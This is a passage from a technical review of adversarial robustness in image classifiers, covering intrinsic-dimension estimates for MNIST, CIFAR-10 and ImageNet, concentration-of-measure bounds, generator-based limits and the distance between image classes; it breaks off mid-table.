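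The two-nearest-neighbour estimator uses only the ratio of each point's second-neighbour distance to its first. In d dimensions, this ratio exceeds t with probability t^(−d). The second neighbour is therefore more than 10% farther away than the first for 83% of points in two dimensions, but for only 15% in 20 dimensions.

Both methods assume that neighbours are close enough for the surface to look flat and the density constant, and few datasets are large enough for that. If N points evenly fill a d-dimensional ball of radius 1, the point nearest the centre is about N^(−1/d) away. For the 5,000 training images in each CIFAR-10 class, with d = 20, that distance would be about 0.65, and halving it would take about a million times as many images. With so few points, the estimates come out too low. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential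 misalignment*, therefore treat the two-nearest-neighbour estimate as a lower bound on the true dimension unless the number of samples is exponential in d.

The participation ratio doesn't use neighbours at all. Let v_i be the variance of the images along their i-th principal component. Then

participation ratio = (Σ v_i)² / Σ v_i².

If m directions share the variance equally and the rest have none, the participation ratio is m. It can be higher or lower than the intrinsic dimension. A curve that winds through 100 directions has an intrinsic dimension of 1 but can have a participation ratio near 100. A cloud of points that is very long in one direction and short in many others has a participation ratio near 1 but a high intrinsic dimension.

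Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues (2022), in *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold*, used a diffusion model, a neural network that learns to remove noise from images. The network approximates the score, the direction in which the density of noisy images rises fastest. They proved that very close to the surface, the score points back towards it at right angles. To estimate the dimension at one image, they made 4n slightly noisy copies, computed the score at each and counted the independent directions the scores span. These are the n − d directions that lead off the surface, so subtracting their number from n gives d.

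In *A Geometric View of Data Complexity*, Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) proposed a faster method that uses the density. Gaussian noise with standard deviation s thickens the surface in n − d directions, so the density at an image falls like s^(d−n) as s grows. The slope of the log density against log s is therefore d − n.

### Estimates for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

*Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (Huang, Chen and Chung, September 2026) gives new estimates. Its method combines distances with the angles between the directions to an image's neighbours. In high dimension these directions are nearly perpendicular, and the angles vary less as d grows. The method compares both measurements with samples simulated at each candidate dimension, which offsets some of the error from small samples.

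| Study | Method | Images | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pope and colleagues | Nearest-neighbour likelihood | Whole dataset | 7–13 | 13–26 | 26–43 |
| Huang and colleagues | Two nearest neighbours | Two classes from each | 12–15 | 26 | 31–36 |
| Huang and colleagues | Distances and angles | Two classes from each | 14–20 | 32–34 | 39–59 |
| Salvatore and colleagues | Two nearest neighbours | Single classes | – | about 20 | – |
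| Salvatore and colleagues | Participation ratio | Single classes | – | about 10 | – |
| Stanczuk and colleagues | Diffusion model | Single digits | 66–152 | – | – |

Salvatore and colleagues describe ImageNet's classes as roughly 20-dimensional. For 224 × 224-pixel photographs of scenes such as bedrooms, they found a participation ratio of about 20 and a two-nearest-neighbour dimension of about 45.

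A single estimate for a dataset does not show how dimension varies between its classes. Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, applied the likelihood estimator to each class separately and found a wide range of dimensions within MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They argue that the classes form separate surfaces. To test this, they used image generators that transform random noise continuously and so cannot produce a disconnected set. One generator per class, with the same total computing, produced more realistic images than one generator for the whole dataset. A standard measure of the difference from real images fell from 19.1 to 13.5 on MNIST and from 146.7 to 133.3 on CIFAR-10. Splitting the images at random instead of by class made the results worse, so the extra generators alone do not explain the gain.

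This evidence for separate surfaces is indirect. The result would probably be the same if a narrow region of rare images connected two classes. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 smaller classes, separate generators did worse than a single one, and Brown and colleagues suspect this is because each class had too few images.

### Why the estimates disagree

Estimates of MNIST's intrinsic dimension range from about 13 to 152, mostly because neighbour-based methods give lower figures than diffusion models. There is good evidence that the neighbour-based figures are too low. Stanczuk and colleagues made artificial images with exactly 100 free parameters, such as the brightness of 100 squares. The neighbour-based likelihood estimator put the images' dimension between 34 and 40, and the diffusion method put it between 98 and 100.

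Pope and colleagues ran a similar test with an image generator that turns a list of 128 numbers into a picture. They fixed some of the numbers, varied the rest at random and estimated the dimension of 10,000 pictures of one dog breed. With 8 free numbers, the estimates ranged from 6 to 12, depending on k. With 64, they ranged from 20 to 32, and with all 128 they were no higher. The true dimension could be below 128 because the generator may ignore some of its inputs. Still, an estimator that levels off near 32 can't show that ImageNet's dimension is close to 40, even though ImageNet's larger size should raise that ceiling somewhat.

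In another test, random noise was added to CIFAR-10 images in 256 directions, which guarantees a true dimension of at least 256. The estimated dimension was only between 20 and 28, because the noise was small compared with the differences between images.

The diffusion-based estimates have problems too. Kamkari and colleagues tested Stanczuk and colleagues' method, adapted to a different type of diffusion model, on artificial data of known dimension. With its published settings, the method nearly always gave an estimate close to the total number of coordinates. On a mixture of 10-, 25- and 50-dimensional Gaussians in 100-dimensional space, its average error was 74, compared with 1.8 for Kamkari and colleagues' own method. But the two methods roughly agree on MNIST, where Stanczuk and colleagues' estimates for the ten digits average 119 and Huang and colleagues report an average near 130 using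 Kamkari and colleagues' method.

Stanczuk and colleagues also trained autoencoders, networks that compress each image to a short list of numbers and reconstruct it from them. On MNIST, the reconstruction error was still falling steeply at 13 numbers and levelled off at around 150. This supports the higher figure, although a curved surface can need more coordinates than it has dimensions. A circle has one dimension, but a continuous code needs two numbers to distinguish all its points.

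Estimates disagree partly because they measure dimension at different scales. The surface of a doughnut is two-dimensional up close but looks like a one-dimensional ring from far away. The method of Kamkari and colleagues does not count directions in which the images vary by less than the added noise. Neighbour-based methods work at the scale of the gaps between images, which are large. At the smallest scales, camera noise and compression can push the estimate up towards the number of pixels. The coarse scale is more relevant to concentration of measure because directions in which images hardly vary add little to their spread.

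Differences in contrast also distort estimates of intrinsic dimension. Low-contrast images lie close to the average image, so they become the neighbours of many others, all in roughly the same direction. When Huang and colleagues gave every ImageNet koala picture the same contrast, one version of their estimate rose from 45 to 70 and another from 25 to 72.

Even a single method can give inconsistent results. The two-nearest-neighbour estimate for CIFAR-10 is 11 in Pope and colleagues' work, about 20 in Salvatore and colleagues' and 26 in Huang and colleagues'. The estimate of 11 is for the whole dataset and the others are for single classes, yet a dataset can't have a lower dimension than any of its classes. A similar problem arises inside neural networks, where neighbour-based estimates often rise from one layer to the next. Huang and colleagues report that *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension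 Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) showed that the true dimension cannot rise in this way. The estimates must therefore partly reflect something else, such as how the network stretches distances.

Any single estimate of the intrinsic dimension may be unreliable, but nearly all of them are at least ten times smaller than the number of pixel values for CIFAR-10 and thousands of times smaller for ImageNet. Only the diffusion estimates for MNIST come closer, at a twelfth to a fifth of its 784 pixel values.

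### What low dimension does to the concentration bound

The inequality that Prescott and colleagues proved for Gaussians with unequal spread replaces σ with σ_max, the largest standard deviation in any direction. For an error set E of probability α, under the ℓ2 norm,

μ(E_ε) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + ε/σ_max),

with equality for a half-space cut across the widest direction. The theorem requires the points to vary at least a little in every direction.

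In the spherical example, each of 3,072 directions had a variance of 1, and a budget of 5 enlarged a 1% error set to at least 99.6%. If the same total variance is instead divided equally among 20 directions, with a negligible amount in the others, each of the 20 has a variance of 153.6 and a standard deviation of about 12.4. A typical point is still about 55 from the centre, but a budget of 5 now moves the cut by only 5/12.4, or about 0.40 standard deviations. This enlarges the 1% error set to Φ(−2.33 + 0.40), or about 2.7%. To reach half of all points, an attacker would need a budget of about 29 instead of 2.3.

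The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of directions.

| Directions that share the variance | Standard deviation in each | Least growth of a 1% error set at ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17.5 | 2.1% |
| 20 | 12.4 | 2.7% |
| 40 | 8.8 | 4.0% |
| 152 | 4.5 | 11% |
| 1,000 | 1.8 | 70% |
| 3,072 | 1.0 | 99.6% |

Even at 152 directions, the highest MNIST estimate, the guarantee is only 11%, so the disagreement between estimators matters less here than it might seem.

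Strictly, the number in the first column is a participation ratio. Because the sum Σ v_i² is at most the largest variance times the total variance, the largest variance is at least the total divided by the participation ratio. For a Gaussian with a given participation ratio and total variance, the attacker's guarantee is therefore largest when the variance is shared equally.

Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 with a standard deviation of 0.25, which is roughly right for CIFAR-10. The total variance is then 192, and with a participation ratio of 10, the widest direction has a standard deviation of at least 4.4. If the distribution were Gaussian, a half-space error set cut across that direction and containing 1% of the probability would grow to at most about 1.35% at the customary ℓ2 budget of 0.5. In a spherical Gaussian with the same total variance, it would grow to 37%. Photographs do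 not follow a Gaussian distribution, so these figures are only a guide. But the same kind of cut is possible in any dataset, and Prescott and colleagues also found slowly growing half-spaces in real image datasets.

Low dimension weakens the bound only because the total variation is fixed, so fewer directions means more variation in each. If the standard deviation were 1 in each of the 20 directions, the guarantee would still be 99.6%.

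A high participation ratio doesn't imply concentration either. Stanczuk and colleagues used a test curve whose 100 coordinates are sin t, sin 2t, up to sin 100t. Its variance is the same in all 100 directions, so its participation ratio is 100. Expanding a 1% error set by a distance of 5 would cover almost all of a spherical Gaussian with the same variance. If the errors on the curve fill one short stretch, the same expansion extends that stretch only slightly at each end, from 1% of the curve to about 1.4%. The bound can therefore fail for a curved surface of low intrinsic dimension even when a variance-based estimate of its dimension is high.

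The theorem also covers the ℓ∞ norm, where the number of dimensions hardly matters. Suppose the pixel values are independent Gaussians, each with a standard deviation of 0.25, and the errors are the images where one particular value falls below a low threshold. An ℓ∞ perturbation of 8/255 moves that threshold by about 0.13 standard deviations, so the error set grows from 1% to 1.4%. Correlations between pixels can't raise that figure, because the same threshold on one pixel can still define the errors.

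### Directions that lead off the data surface

All of these calculations concern the most robust arrangement of errors, and they count only errors with nonzero probability. If images lie exactly on a surface, the space around it has probability zero. The concentration theorems therefore do not cover a classifier that is right everywhere on the surface and wrong everywhere else. Its error rate would be zero, yet every image would have adversarial examples arbitrarily close to it.

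Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, argue that real networks show a milder form of this failure. They model each class as a k-dimensional surface in n-dimensional space, with codimension n − k. For CIFAR-10, the codimension is about 3,050 if k is 20 and 2,920 if k is 152, so the uncertainty about k makes little difference. To be robust, a classifier must be correct at every point within ε of each surface. These points form a tube with the full n dimensions, even though the training images lie on a surface with only k.

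A classifier robust to perturbations of size up to ε exists whenever the classes lie more than 2ε apart. Its boundary consists of the points equally close to the two nearest classes. So high codimension doesn't rule out a robust classifier.

Learning such a classifier is harder. A common method is adversarial training, in which the network trains on altered images within ε of the originals. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell asked how much of the tube these small balls around the training images cover. For ℓ2 balls around N training images, and ε small compared with the curvature of the surface, the share is at most roughly

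(2π/(n − k))^(k/2) · N·εᵏ/V,

where V is the k-dimensional volume of the surface. With k = 20 and n = 3,072, the first factor is about 10^(−27). Even a training set with one image for every patch of the surface ε wide would leave practically all of the tube uncovered.

This limit applies to methods that guarantee nothing outside the balls, but trained networks do better. Few CIFAR-10 test images lie within 8/255 of a training image in the ℓ∞ norm, yet the most robust networks still classify about three quarters of the test images correctly under the strongest attacks tried. The robustness gained from adversarial training must therefore extend to much of the tube outside the balls.

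In Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's analysis, a nearest-neighbour classifier is correct throughout the tube if the training images sample the surface densely enough, because it gives each input the label of the closest training image. The required density depends on the distance between the classes but not on the codimension. For two parallel flat surfaces, a method that is reliable only inside the balls needs at least 2^(k/2) times as many examples as the nearest-neighbour classifier, or about a thousand times as many when k is 20. However, the number of images in a dense sample still grows exponentially with k.

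Low intrinsic dimension is an advantage for nearest-neighbour methods. *GradID* (Razmjoo, Sharifian and Shouraki, 2025) describes a theorem by Amsaleg and colleagues on classifiers that take a vote among the nearest training images. It states that the expected perturbation needed to change the label is inversely proportional to the intrinsic dimension around the image. This is because the distances to an image's neighbours become more similar as the dimension rises, the same effect that the estimators use. In two dimensions, the hundredth-nearest neighbour is about ten times as far away as the nearest, but in 20 dimensions it is only about 1.26 times as far, so a small move can change which images are closest. Vulnerability therefore grows with the dimension of the data in this theorem, whereas in Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's result it grows with the number of directions the data do not use.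 The two results are compatible because they concern different learning methods.

*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) gives the most direct account of the unused directions for neural networks. The paper covers networks with one hidden layer, trained on data that lie in a flat subspace. Each hidden unit multiplies the input by a list of weights, which start out random. Every training step changes these weights by a combination of the training inputs, which all lie in the subspace, so the part of the weights at right angles to the subspace never changes. This part has no effect on the network's output for the training data, but it makes the network respond to any input that leaves the subspace. Melamed and colleagues proved that small ℓ2 changes in these directions can flip the network's answer. Smaller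 starting weights make the network more robust, and so does a penalty on large weights, which shrinks the leftover part at every step.

In MNIST, for example, the corner pixels are always black, so in a fully connected network the weights on those pixels keep their random starting values unless a penalty shrinks them. An attacker who brightens the corners slightly exploits weights that were never fitted to the data. If there are g such pixels and the network's output has a random slope of typical size s along each, changing all of them by ε in the worst direction shifts the output by about 0.8·ε·s·g. With more unused pixels, a smaller change to each is enough to produce the same shift, unless the starting weights shrink as fast as the number of pixels grows.

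Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, connected this weakness to the gap between the number of pixels and the intrinsic dimension. For networks with one hidden layer, they proved that a larger gap doesn't harm accuracy on ordinary data but makes a normally trained network more vulnerable to changes that lead off the surface. The accuracy result is consistent with an experiment by Pope and colleagues, who resized the same generated pictures to between 16 and 256 pixels a side and found that the number of training images needed for a given test error hardly changed. Ordinary test accuracy is therefore a poor indicator of this vulnerability.

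Photographs usually vary at least slightly in every direction, so proofs that assume the data lie in a flat subspace do not apply to them exactly. But a similar effect remains in directions where the variation is small. When a linear model is trained by gradient descent on squared error, the weight along each principal component is corrected at a rate proportional to the variance of the data along it. If one component has a millionth of the variance of another, its weight takes a million times as many steps to correct, and training normally stops long before that.

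## Carrying the theorems over to images with generative models

The concentration theorems require a distribution with known geometry, and nobody has a formula for the distribution of photographs. One substitute is the distribution of pictures made by an image generator, which turns a list of random numbers (the noise) into a picture. The noise usually follows a spherical Gaussian, whose concentration function is known exactly. If small changes to the noise make only small changes to the picture, the Gaussian's concentration carries over to the pictures and limits the robustness of every classifier of generated images. Whether it also limits classifiers of photographs depends on how closely the distribution of generated pictures matches that of photographs.

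### From noise to images

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) derived a limit of this kind in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*. A generator g that turns noise z into an image g(z) has Lipschitz constant L if moving z by a distance t never moves the image by more than L·t.

A classifier of images also divides up the noise, since every z leads to an image with some predicted label. Suppose it predicts ten labels equally often. The noise that leads to any label other than "cat" has probability 0.9. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, expanding that set by t = 0.16 raises its probability to at least Φ(1.28 + 0.16), or 92.5%. The expansion therefore takes in at least a quarter of the noise that leads to cats. For that quarter, moving the noise by 0.16 changes the predicted label, and the image moves by at most 0.16·L. If label i has probability pᵢ, the general result is

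share of images whose label changes within ε ≥ Σᵢ [Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − pᵢ) + ε/L) − (1 − pᵢ)].

When no label has more than half of the probability, this share is at least 1 − √(π/2)·e^(−ε²/(2L²)), so a change of 2L is enough for at least 83% of images. A list of 100 noise values has a typical length of 10. If images have the same typical length as the noise and L is 1, a change of 2L is a fifth of an image's length. With 10,000 noise values, it would be a fiftieth.

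This argument doesn't require the classifier to make mistakes or the image distribution to have low density in the pixel cube. It resembles the class-volume form but uses the probability of the noise instead of volume in the cube, so it still applies when classes are localised.

The theorem also applies to the ground-truth labelling. If a generator is so smooth that a change of 0.5 alters most predictions of any classifier, the same change must also alter most true labels, which contradicts the premise that the change is too small to affect them. For a perfect classifier, the neighbour that the theorem guarantees is a correctly labelled image of another class. Fawzi and colleagues accept this consequence, and write that if people do withstand small perturbations, smooth generators with very many noise dimensions cannot describe natural images.

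### The limits for SVHN and CIFAR-10

Fawzi and colleagues tested the bound on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of colour photographs of house numbers. For each dataset they trained a DCGAN, an early generative adversarial network (GAN) that generates each image from 100 noise values. A GAN learns to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. The table shows the size of change needed to alter the labels of the most easily changed quarter of generated images, as a percentage of a typical image's length as a vector.

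| Dataset and classifier | Error rate | Theoretical limit | Measured, changed image still a generator output | Measured, any change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, LeNet | 11% | 36% | 3.3% | 0.39% |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 4.8% | 36% | 3.1% | 1.1% |
| SVHN, ResNet-101 | 4.2% | 36% | 3.1% | 1.4% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 5.5% | 10% | 0.48% | 0.023% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 3.9% | 10% | 0.59% | 0.020% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet with adversarial training | 16.0% | 10% | 0.83% | 0.20% |

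The limits are 11 to 21 times the measured values for changes that stay on the generator's output, and 26 to 500 times the measured values for unrestricted changes. The match is much closer in the noise space, where the limit is 1.6% of the typical noise length and the classifiers' labels changed at 0.25% to 0.66%. Much of the gap must therefore come from using L, a worst-case figure, to convert distances between noise values into distances between images.

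A typical CIFAR-10 image has an ℓ2 length of about 30 if pixel values run from 0 to 1, so the 10% limit is a change of about 3. If the lengths are measured on the generator's own scale, which runs from −1 to 1, the limit is about 1.4. Both are roughly three to six times the usual budget of 0.5. At 0.5, if the generator stretches short steps in proportion, the theorem would guarantee a label change for only about 5% to 10% of images.

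The adversarially trained network of 2018 changed its label for a quarter of generated images under changes between 0.03 and 0.06 long. The most robust CIFAR-10 network today fails on about a quarter of test photographs under ℓ∞ changes of 8/255, which are at most 1.74 long in the ℓ2 norm. Networks may therefore have moved much closer to the limit since 2018, but these figures can't show how close, because an ℓ2 attacker might need a change far shorter than 1.74.

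### Separate generators for separate classes

A single smooth generator has to pass continuously from one class to the next. To avoid this, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models*, used a separate generator for each class. Their theorem belongs to the error-set form. If a classifier has error rate αᵢ on class i, whose generator has constant Lᵢ, then

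adversarial risk ≥ Σᵢ pᵢ·Φ(Φ⁻¹(αᵢ) + ε/Lᵢ) − δ,

where pᵢ is now the share of images in class i. The constant Lᵢ only has to hold near most noise values, and δ is the probability of the exceptions. With an error rate of 15%, L = 15 and ε = 3, the risk is at least Φ(−1.04 + 0.2), or about 20%.

Zhang and colleagues generated MNIST digits and downsampled 32 × 32 pixel images of ten ImageNet classes. They trained robust classifiers on the generated images, so the limits and the measured accuracies apply to the same distribution.

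| Generated dataset | ℓ2 budget | Highest possible robust accuracy | Best trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| MNIST | 2 | 97.8% | 83.5% |
| MNIST | 3 | 97.2% | 58.9% |
| Ten ImageNet classes | 1 | 83.5% | 68.5% |
| Ten ImageNet classes | 2 | 81.8% | 49.1% |
| Ten ImageNet classes | 3 | 80.0% | 27.8% |

The limits assume that every class has an error rate of at least 1.5% on MNIST and 15% on the ImageNet classes, close to the error rates of the most accurate trained classifiers on unaltered images. Most of the limit therefore comes from errors that classifiers make without an attack. On the ImageNet classes, the limit implies that an attack with a budget of 3 lowers accuracy by at least another five percentage points, while the best classifier lost more than fifty.

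Zhang and colleagues conclude that the inevitability results do not apply to real image distributions, which goes further than their evidence supports. A limit of 80% means that this theorem doesn't rule out a much more robust classifier, but such a classifier might still not exist for other reasons.

They also report that a single generator for all MNIST digits had a constant of about 27, compared with 8 to 10 for the separate generators of the digits 0 to 4. With the larger constant, they say, the 2018 bound is vacuous for budgets below 3. This is true of the simplified exponential formula, but the full sum, for ten equally common labels, still guarantees that about 18% of images change label at a budget of 3.

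### A transport inequality for each class

Dohmatob (2018), in *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness*, did without a generator and assumed concentration within each class directly. The assumption is Talagrand's transport inequality. A class with distribution μ satisfies it with constant σ if, for every other distribution ν,

W₂(ν, μ) ≤ σ·√(2·KL(ν‖μ)).

Here W₂ is the smallest root-mean-square distance that probability must move to turn μ into ν, and KL, the relative entropy, measures how much ν's probabilities differ from μ's. Let ν be the class restricted to its misclassified images, which have probability α. The relative entropy is then ln(1/α), so the root-mean-square distance from the images of the class to the nearest misclassified image is at most σ√(2 ln(1/α)). For an error rate of 1%, this bound is about 3σ. For perturbations of up to twice this distance, robust accuracy on the class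 is at most 1%.

The inequality holds for Gaussians, for uniform distributions on spheres and, with σ = L, for the output of a smooth generator fed standard Gaussian noise, so Dohmatob recovers the results for spheres and generators as special cases. But gaps within a class weaken the inequality. If a class consists of two equally common groups of images a distance D apart, σ must be at least 0.42D, because expanding one group by less than D takes in no images from the other.

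Dohmatob didn't estimate σ for any real class. The test on real data used an MNIST network with 98% accuracy, whose robust accuracy fell slowly and then steeply as the ℓ∞ budget grew. Dohmatob takes this as a hint that MNIST is concentrated, and says more experiments are needed. The result is weak evidence, because robust accuracy would fall in the same way for any network if most images lie at similar distances from its decision boundary.

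A corollary for the ℓ∞ norm, which divides the necessary budget by √n, is false as stated. A classifier that errs only when a single pixel value falls below a low threshold is again a counterexample. For a spherical Gaussian with σ = 1 in 3,072 dimensions and an error rate of 1%, the corollary implies that ℓ∞ changes of 0.11 raise the risk to at least 99%, but they raise it only to 1.3%. The corollary converts between the norms in the wrong direction. An ℓ2 change can fall entirely on one coordinate, so an ℓ∞ attacker may need the same budget as an ℓ2 attacker.

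### Estimates of the generator's smoothness

L is hard to compute exactly for a large network, so both generator studies estimated it by searching for small changes in the noise that produce large changes in the image. Fawzi and colleagues took 100 noise values and used gradient ascent to look near each one for the largest change in the image, though gradient ascent can stop short of the true maximum. Zhang and colleagues took 1,000 noise values, tried 2,000 random neighbours of each, and kept the largest ratio of image change to noise change. They acknowledge that this underestimates L.

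The error in estimating L could be large. If one direction in a 100-dimensional noise space stretches far more than the others, the best aligned of 2,000 random directions has only about a third of its length along that direction, and the estimate of L will be about a third of the true value. Too low an L makes the theoretical limit too strict. Correcting this would strengthen Zhang and colleagues' finding of a large gap between the limits and trained classifiers, but the 10% limit for CIFAR-10 is an estimate and could be too low.

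A single constant also hides large differences between images. Krusinga, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the (un)interpretability of natural image distributions using generative models*, calculated the density of generated images from how much the generator stretches the noise around them:

density of g(z) = density of z / √det(JᵀJ),

where J is the matrix of rates at which the pixel values change with the noise values. The divisor is the factor by which the generator enlarges a small volume of noise. They then trained a second network to predict this density for any image.

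On MNIST, the digit 1 had by far the highest densities, even when the generator was trained without any 1s. A model trained only on CIFAR-10 gave MNIST digits higher densities than most CIFAR-10 photographs. Krusinga and colleagues explain that simple, smooth images occupy a region of very high density but tiny volume, so the region holds hardly any of the probability. The densities of training and test images had nearly the same spread, which is evidence against memorisation, though the estimates for both sets could share the same errors.

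Krusinga and colleagues do not discuss robustness, but their result matters for the choice of L. Generated images are densest where the generator stretches the noise least, so a value of L set by the most stretched images probably understates how close together simple images lie. The densities can't supply the bound U_c for the pixel-cube theorem, because they are defined on a surface of at most 100 dimensions, which has no volume in the cube.

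### Bridges between classes and missing images

If real classes form separate surfaces, as the experiments of Brown and colleagues suggest, a continuous generator must also produce images between them that don't occur in reality. Any classifier must switch labels somewhere among these images, and those near the switch count towards the share that the 2018 theorem guarantees.

In *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?*, Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022) calculated how large a generator's Lipschitz constant L must be to avoid bridges between clusters. To reproduce two equally common Gaussian clusters with standard deviation s, a distance D apart, L must be at least s·e^(D²/(8s²)), which is about 270,000s at D = 10s. If two equally common groups are completely separate, no finite L is enough. For example, a generator with L = 15 must misplace at least 13% of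 the probability when such groups lie 10 apart. A small L therefore gives a strict limit, but for the wrong distribution, and an L large enough to fit the data makes the limit weak.

Fawzi and colleagues' smoothness condition permits a generator that jumps between classes. But if the generator jumps by a distance J, the theorem guarantees nothing for perturbations smaller than J.

Generators can also miss parts of the data. *Disconnected Manifold Learning for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) describes a trade-off in which a GAN can either cover every separate group and produce some unrealistic images, or drop some groups and produce fewer unrealistic images. In a toy experiment with 25 well-separated groups in *Learning disconnected manifolds* (2020), the share of samples that could land on real data fell close to zero. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*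 (2026) describes a similar problem in models that imitate actions, which drop groups when techniques restrict the constant too much. Missing groups matter for the error-set form because if a classifier's mistakes all fall on kinds of photograph that the generator never produces, its error rate on generated images is zero and the bound gives no information.

Fawzi and colleagues proved a version of their theorem for imperfect generators. If the generated distribution can be turned into the real one by moving images an average distance of Δ, the limit on the average perturbation rises by Δ. They do not estimate Δ for their generators. For the limit to fall below the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5, Δ would also have to be below 0.5. The typical photograph would then need a generated counterpart that differs by only about two brightness steps per pixel value, which would be hard to achieve with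 a generator that has 100 noise values.

Tam and Dunson (2025) proved in *On the Statistical Capacity of Deep Generative Models* that smooth generators fed with Gaussian noise produce concentrated output whatever data they learn from. They trained GANs on 10,000 points from a Cauchy distribution, which often yields extreme values. The networks reproduced the centre of the distribution but none of the outliers. Photographs have bounded pixel values, so extreme values are not the problem for them. But the proof means that concentration in generated images is no evidence of concentration in photographs, since the generators would produce it either way.

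### Perturbations that leave the generator's output

The proofs construct adversarial examples that the generator could produce. A real attacker has no such restriction, so any limit on robustness that holds for generated changes also holds for arbitrary ones. Fawzi and colleagues showed that a classifier can be modified so that its robustness to arbitrary changes is at least half the original's robustness to generated ones. The modified classifier finds the generated image nearest to its input and returns the original classifier's label for that image. If an attacker moves a generated image x by a distance r, the nearest generated image to the result is at most r away from it, and so at most 2r from x. The attack can therefore change the label only if a generated image with a different label lies within 2r of x.

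Ordinary classifiers don't work this way. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, unrestricted changes were about 21 times smaller than generated ones for the VGG network and 30 times smaller for the ordinary Wide ResNet. Adversarial training reduced the ratio to about four. So most of the ordinary networks' weakness is to changes that take images outside the generator's output, where concentration of the data has no role.

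Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern when they searched the noise space for adversarial examples. Their trained classifiers were far more robust to changes made by the generator than to arbitrary ones, and on the ImageNet classes they came fairly close to the theoretical limit. In principle, a classifier could keep this robustness against all attacks by copying the trained classifier on generated images and the ground truth everywhere else, but nobody knows how to build one. The search through the noise space is also difficult and may have missed some adversarial examples.

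### Diffusion models

Diffusion models, which turn noise into an image over many denoising steps, have largely replaced GANs as the standard for realistic images. Salmona and colleagues found that diffusion models can fit separate groups of data while the network used at each step stays fairly smooth. The stretching factors of the steps multiply, however, so a hundred steps that each stretch distances by 10% can together stretch them by a factor of nearly 14,000. Tam and Dunson extended their theorem to diffusion models, but its constant is the product of these factors, so it implies very little about small perturbations.

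Nobody appears to have repeated the calculations for SVHN, CIFAR-10 or ImageNet with a diffusion model. The closest work, *Gaussian Universality for Diffusion Models* (Ghane, Bao and colleagues, 2025), proves an approximate form of concentration, provided that no sampling step increases the distance between two vectors. In 10,240 sampling runs for 64 × 64 ImageNet images, the length of the image vector fell at every step. This supports the condition only in part, since two vectors can both become shorter while moving apart.

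Even if the condition holds, the guarantee depends on the standard deviation t₀ of the starting noise, which replaces L. The published formula omits t₀, so it is correct only if t₀ = 1. In practice, t₀ has to be large enough for the noise to hide the picture completely. With t₀ = 10, the guarantee is only that a 1% error set grows to at least about 1.1% at a budget of 0.5. Ghane and colleagues also found that the variance of the generated images falls as a power law across their principal components. A few directions therefore have much larger variance than the rest, which weakens the Gaussian bound.

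## The distance between image classes

Volume and intrinsic dimension describe how the images of one class are spread, but not how far they are from other classes. Cats and dogs could both be localised in the same tiny part of the pixel cube, so a robust classifier also needs the classes to be far enough apart. If a cat image and a dog image are less than 2ε apart, an attacker who can move an image by up to ε can turn either one into the image halfway between them, and any label for that image is wrong for one of the two.

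Except for a few duplicated or mislabelled images, differently labelled images in the standard datasets are more than 2ε apart in ℓ∞ distance, for the usual perturbation budgets ε. A classifier could therefore be perfectly robust on those images. It is much harder to show that one could be perfectly robust on photographs in general.

### Strong localisation

Pal and colleagues combine volume and distance in one condition, strong localisation. It requires a localised set S_k for each class k, with two properties:

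- S_k holds at least 1 − δ of the probability of class k.
- At most γ of the probability of class k lies within ℓ2 distance 2ε of the other classes' sets.

Their Theorem 3.1 states that some classifier then has an adversarial risk of at most δ + γ under ℓ2 changes of size ε.

The classifier assigns label k to every point that is within ε of S_k but not within ε of any other class's set, and it labels all other points arbitrarily. Suppose an image x of class k lies in S_k and is more than 2ε from the other sets. If an attacker moves x by at most ε to a point x′, the label is still k. This is because x′ is within ε of S_k, and if it were also within ε of another class's set, x would be within 2ε of that set, which contradicts the assumption. The images not covered by this argument have a total probability of at most δ + γ.

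The proof never uses the volume of S_k. Distance alone produces the robust classifier, and localisation matters only as a necessary condition.

Pal and colleagues suggest that a different construction might need a distance of only ε instead of 2ε, but that can't work in general. If two equally common classes each lie in a small enough ball, with the centres 1.5ε apart, then the classes are more than ε apart, but a perturbation of at most ε can move any image in either class to the point midway between the centres. Every classifier gives that point a single label, so it fails under attack on at least half of the images.

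The classes may even cross, as long as few images lie near the crossing. In Pal and colleagues' two-subspace example, pixel values run from −1 to 1. Images in class 1 have a first value within w/2 of zero, images in class 2 have a second value within w/2 of zero, and all other values are uniformly random. The classes therefore form two thin slabs that cross at right angles. An image in class 1 has probability w/2 + 2ε of lying within 2ε of the other slab, and the adversarial risk is at most this probability. With w = 0.001 and ε = 0.01, the risk is at most about 2% in any number of dimensions. The slabs' volume shrinks exponentially with dimension only if w does too, but the classifier works whether or not it does.

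### Distances in four datasets

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest image with a different label. They used four datasets, including SVHN, which contains house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, a nine-class selection that they reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. The table shows the smallest distances they found. Two images collide, meaning that an attacker can turn both into the same image, once the perturbation budget reaches half the distance between them.

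| Dataset | Budget ε in their experiments | Closest training images with different labels | Closest test and training images with different labels | Budget at which the first training images collide | Closest training images after random relabelling |
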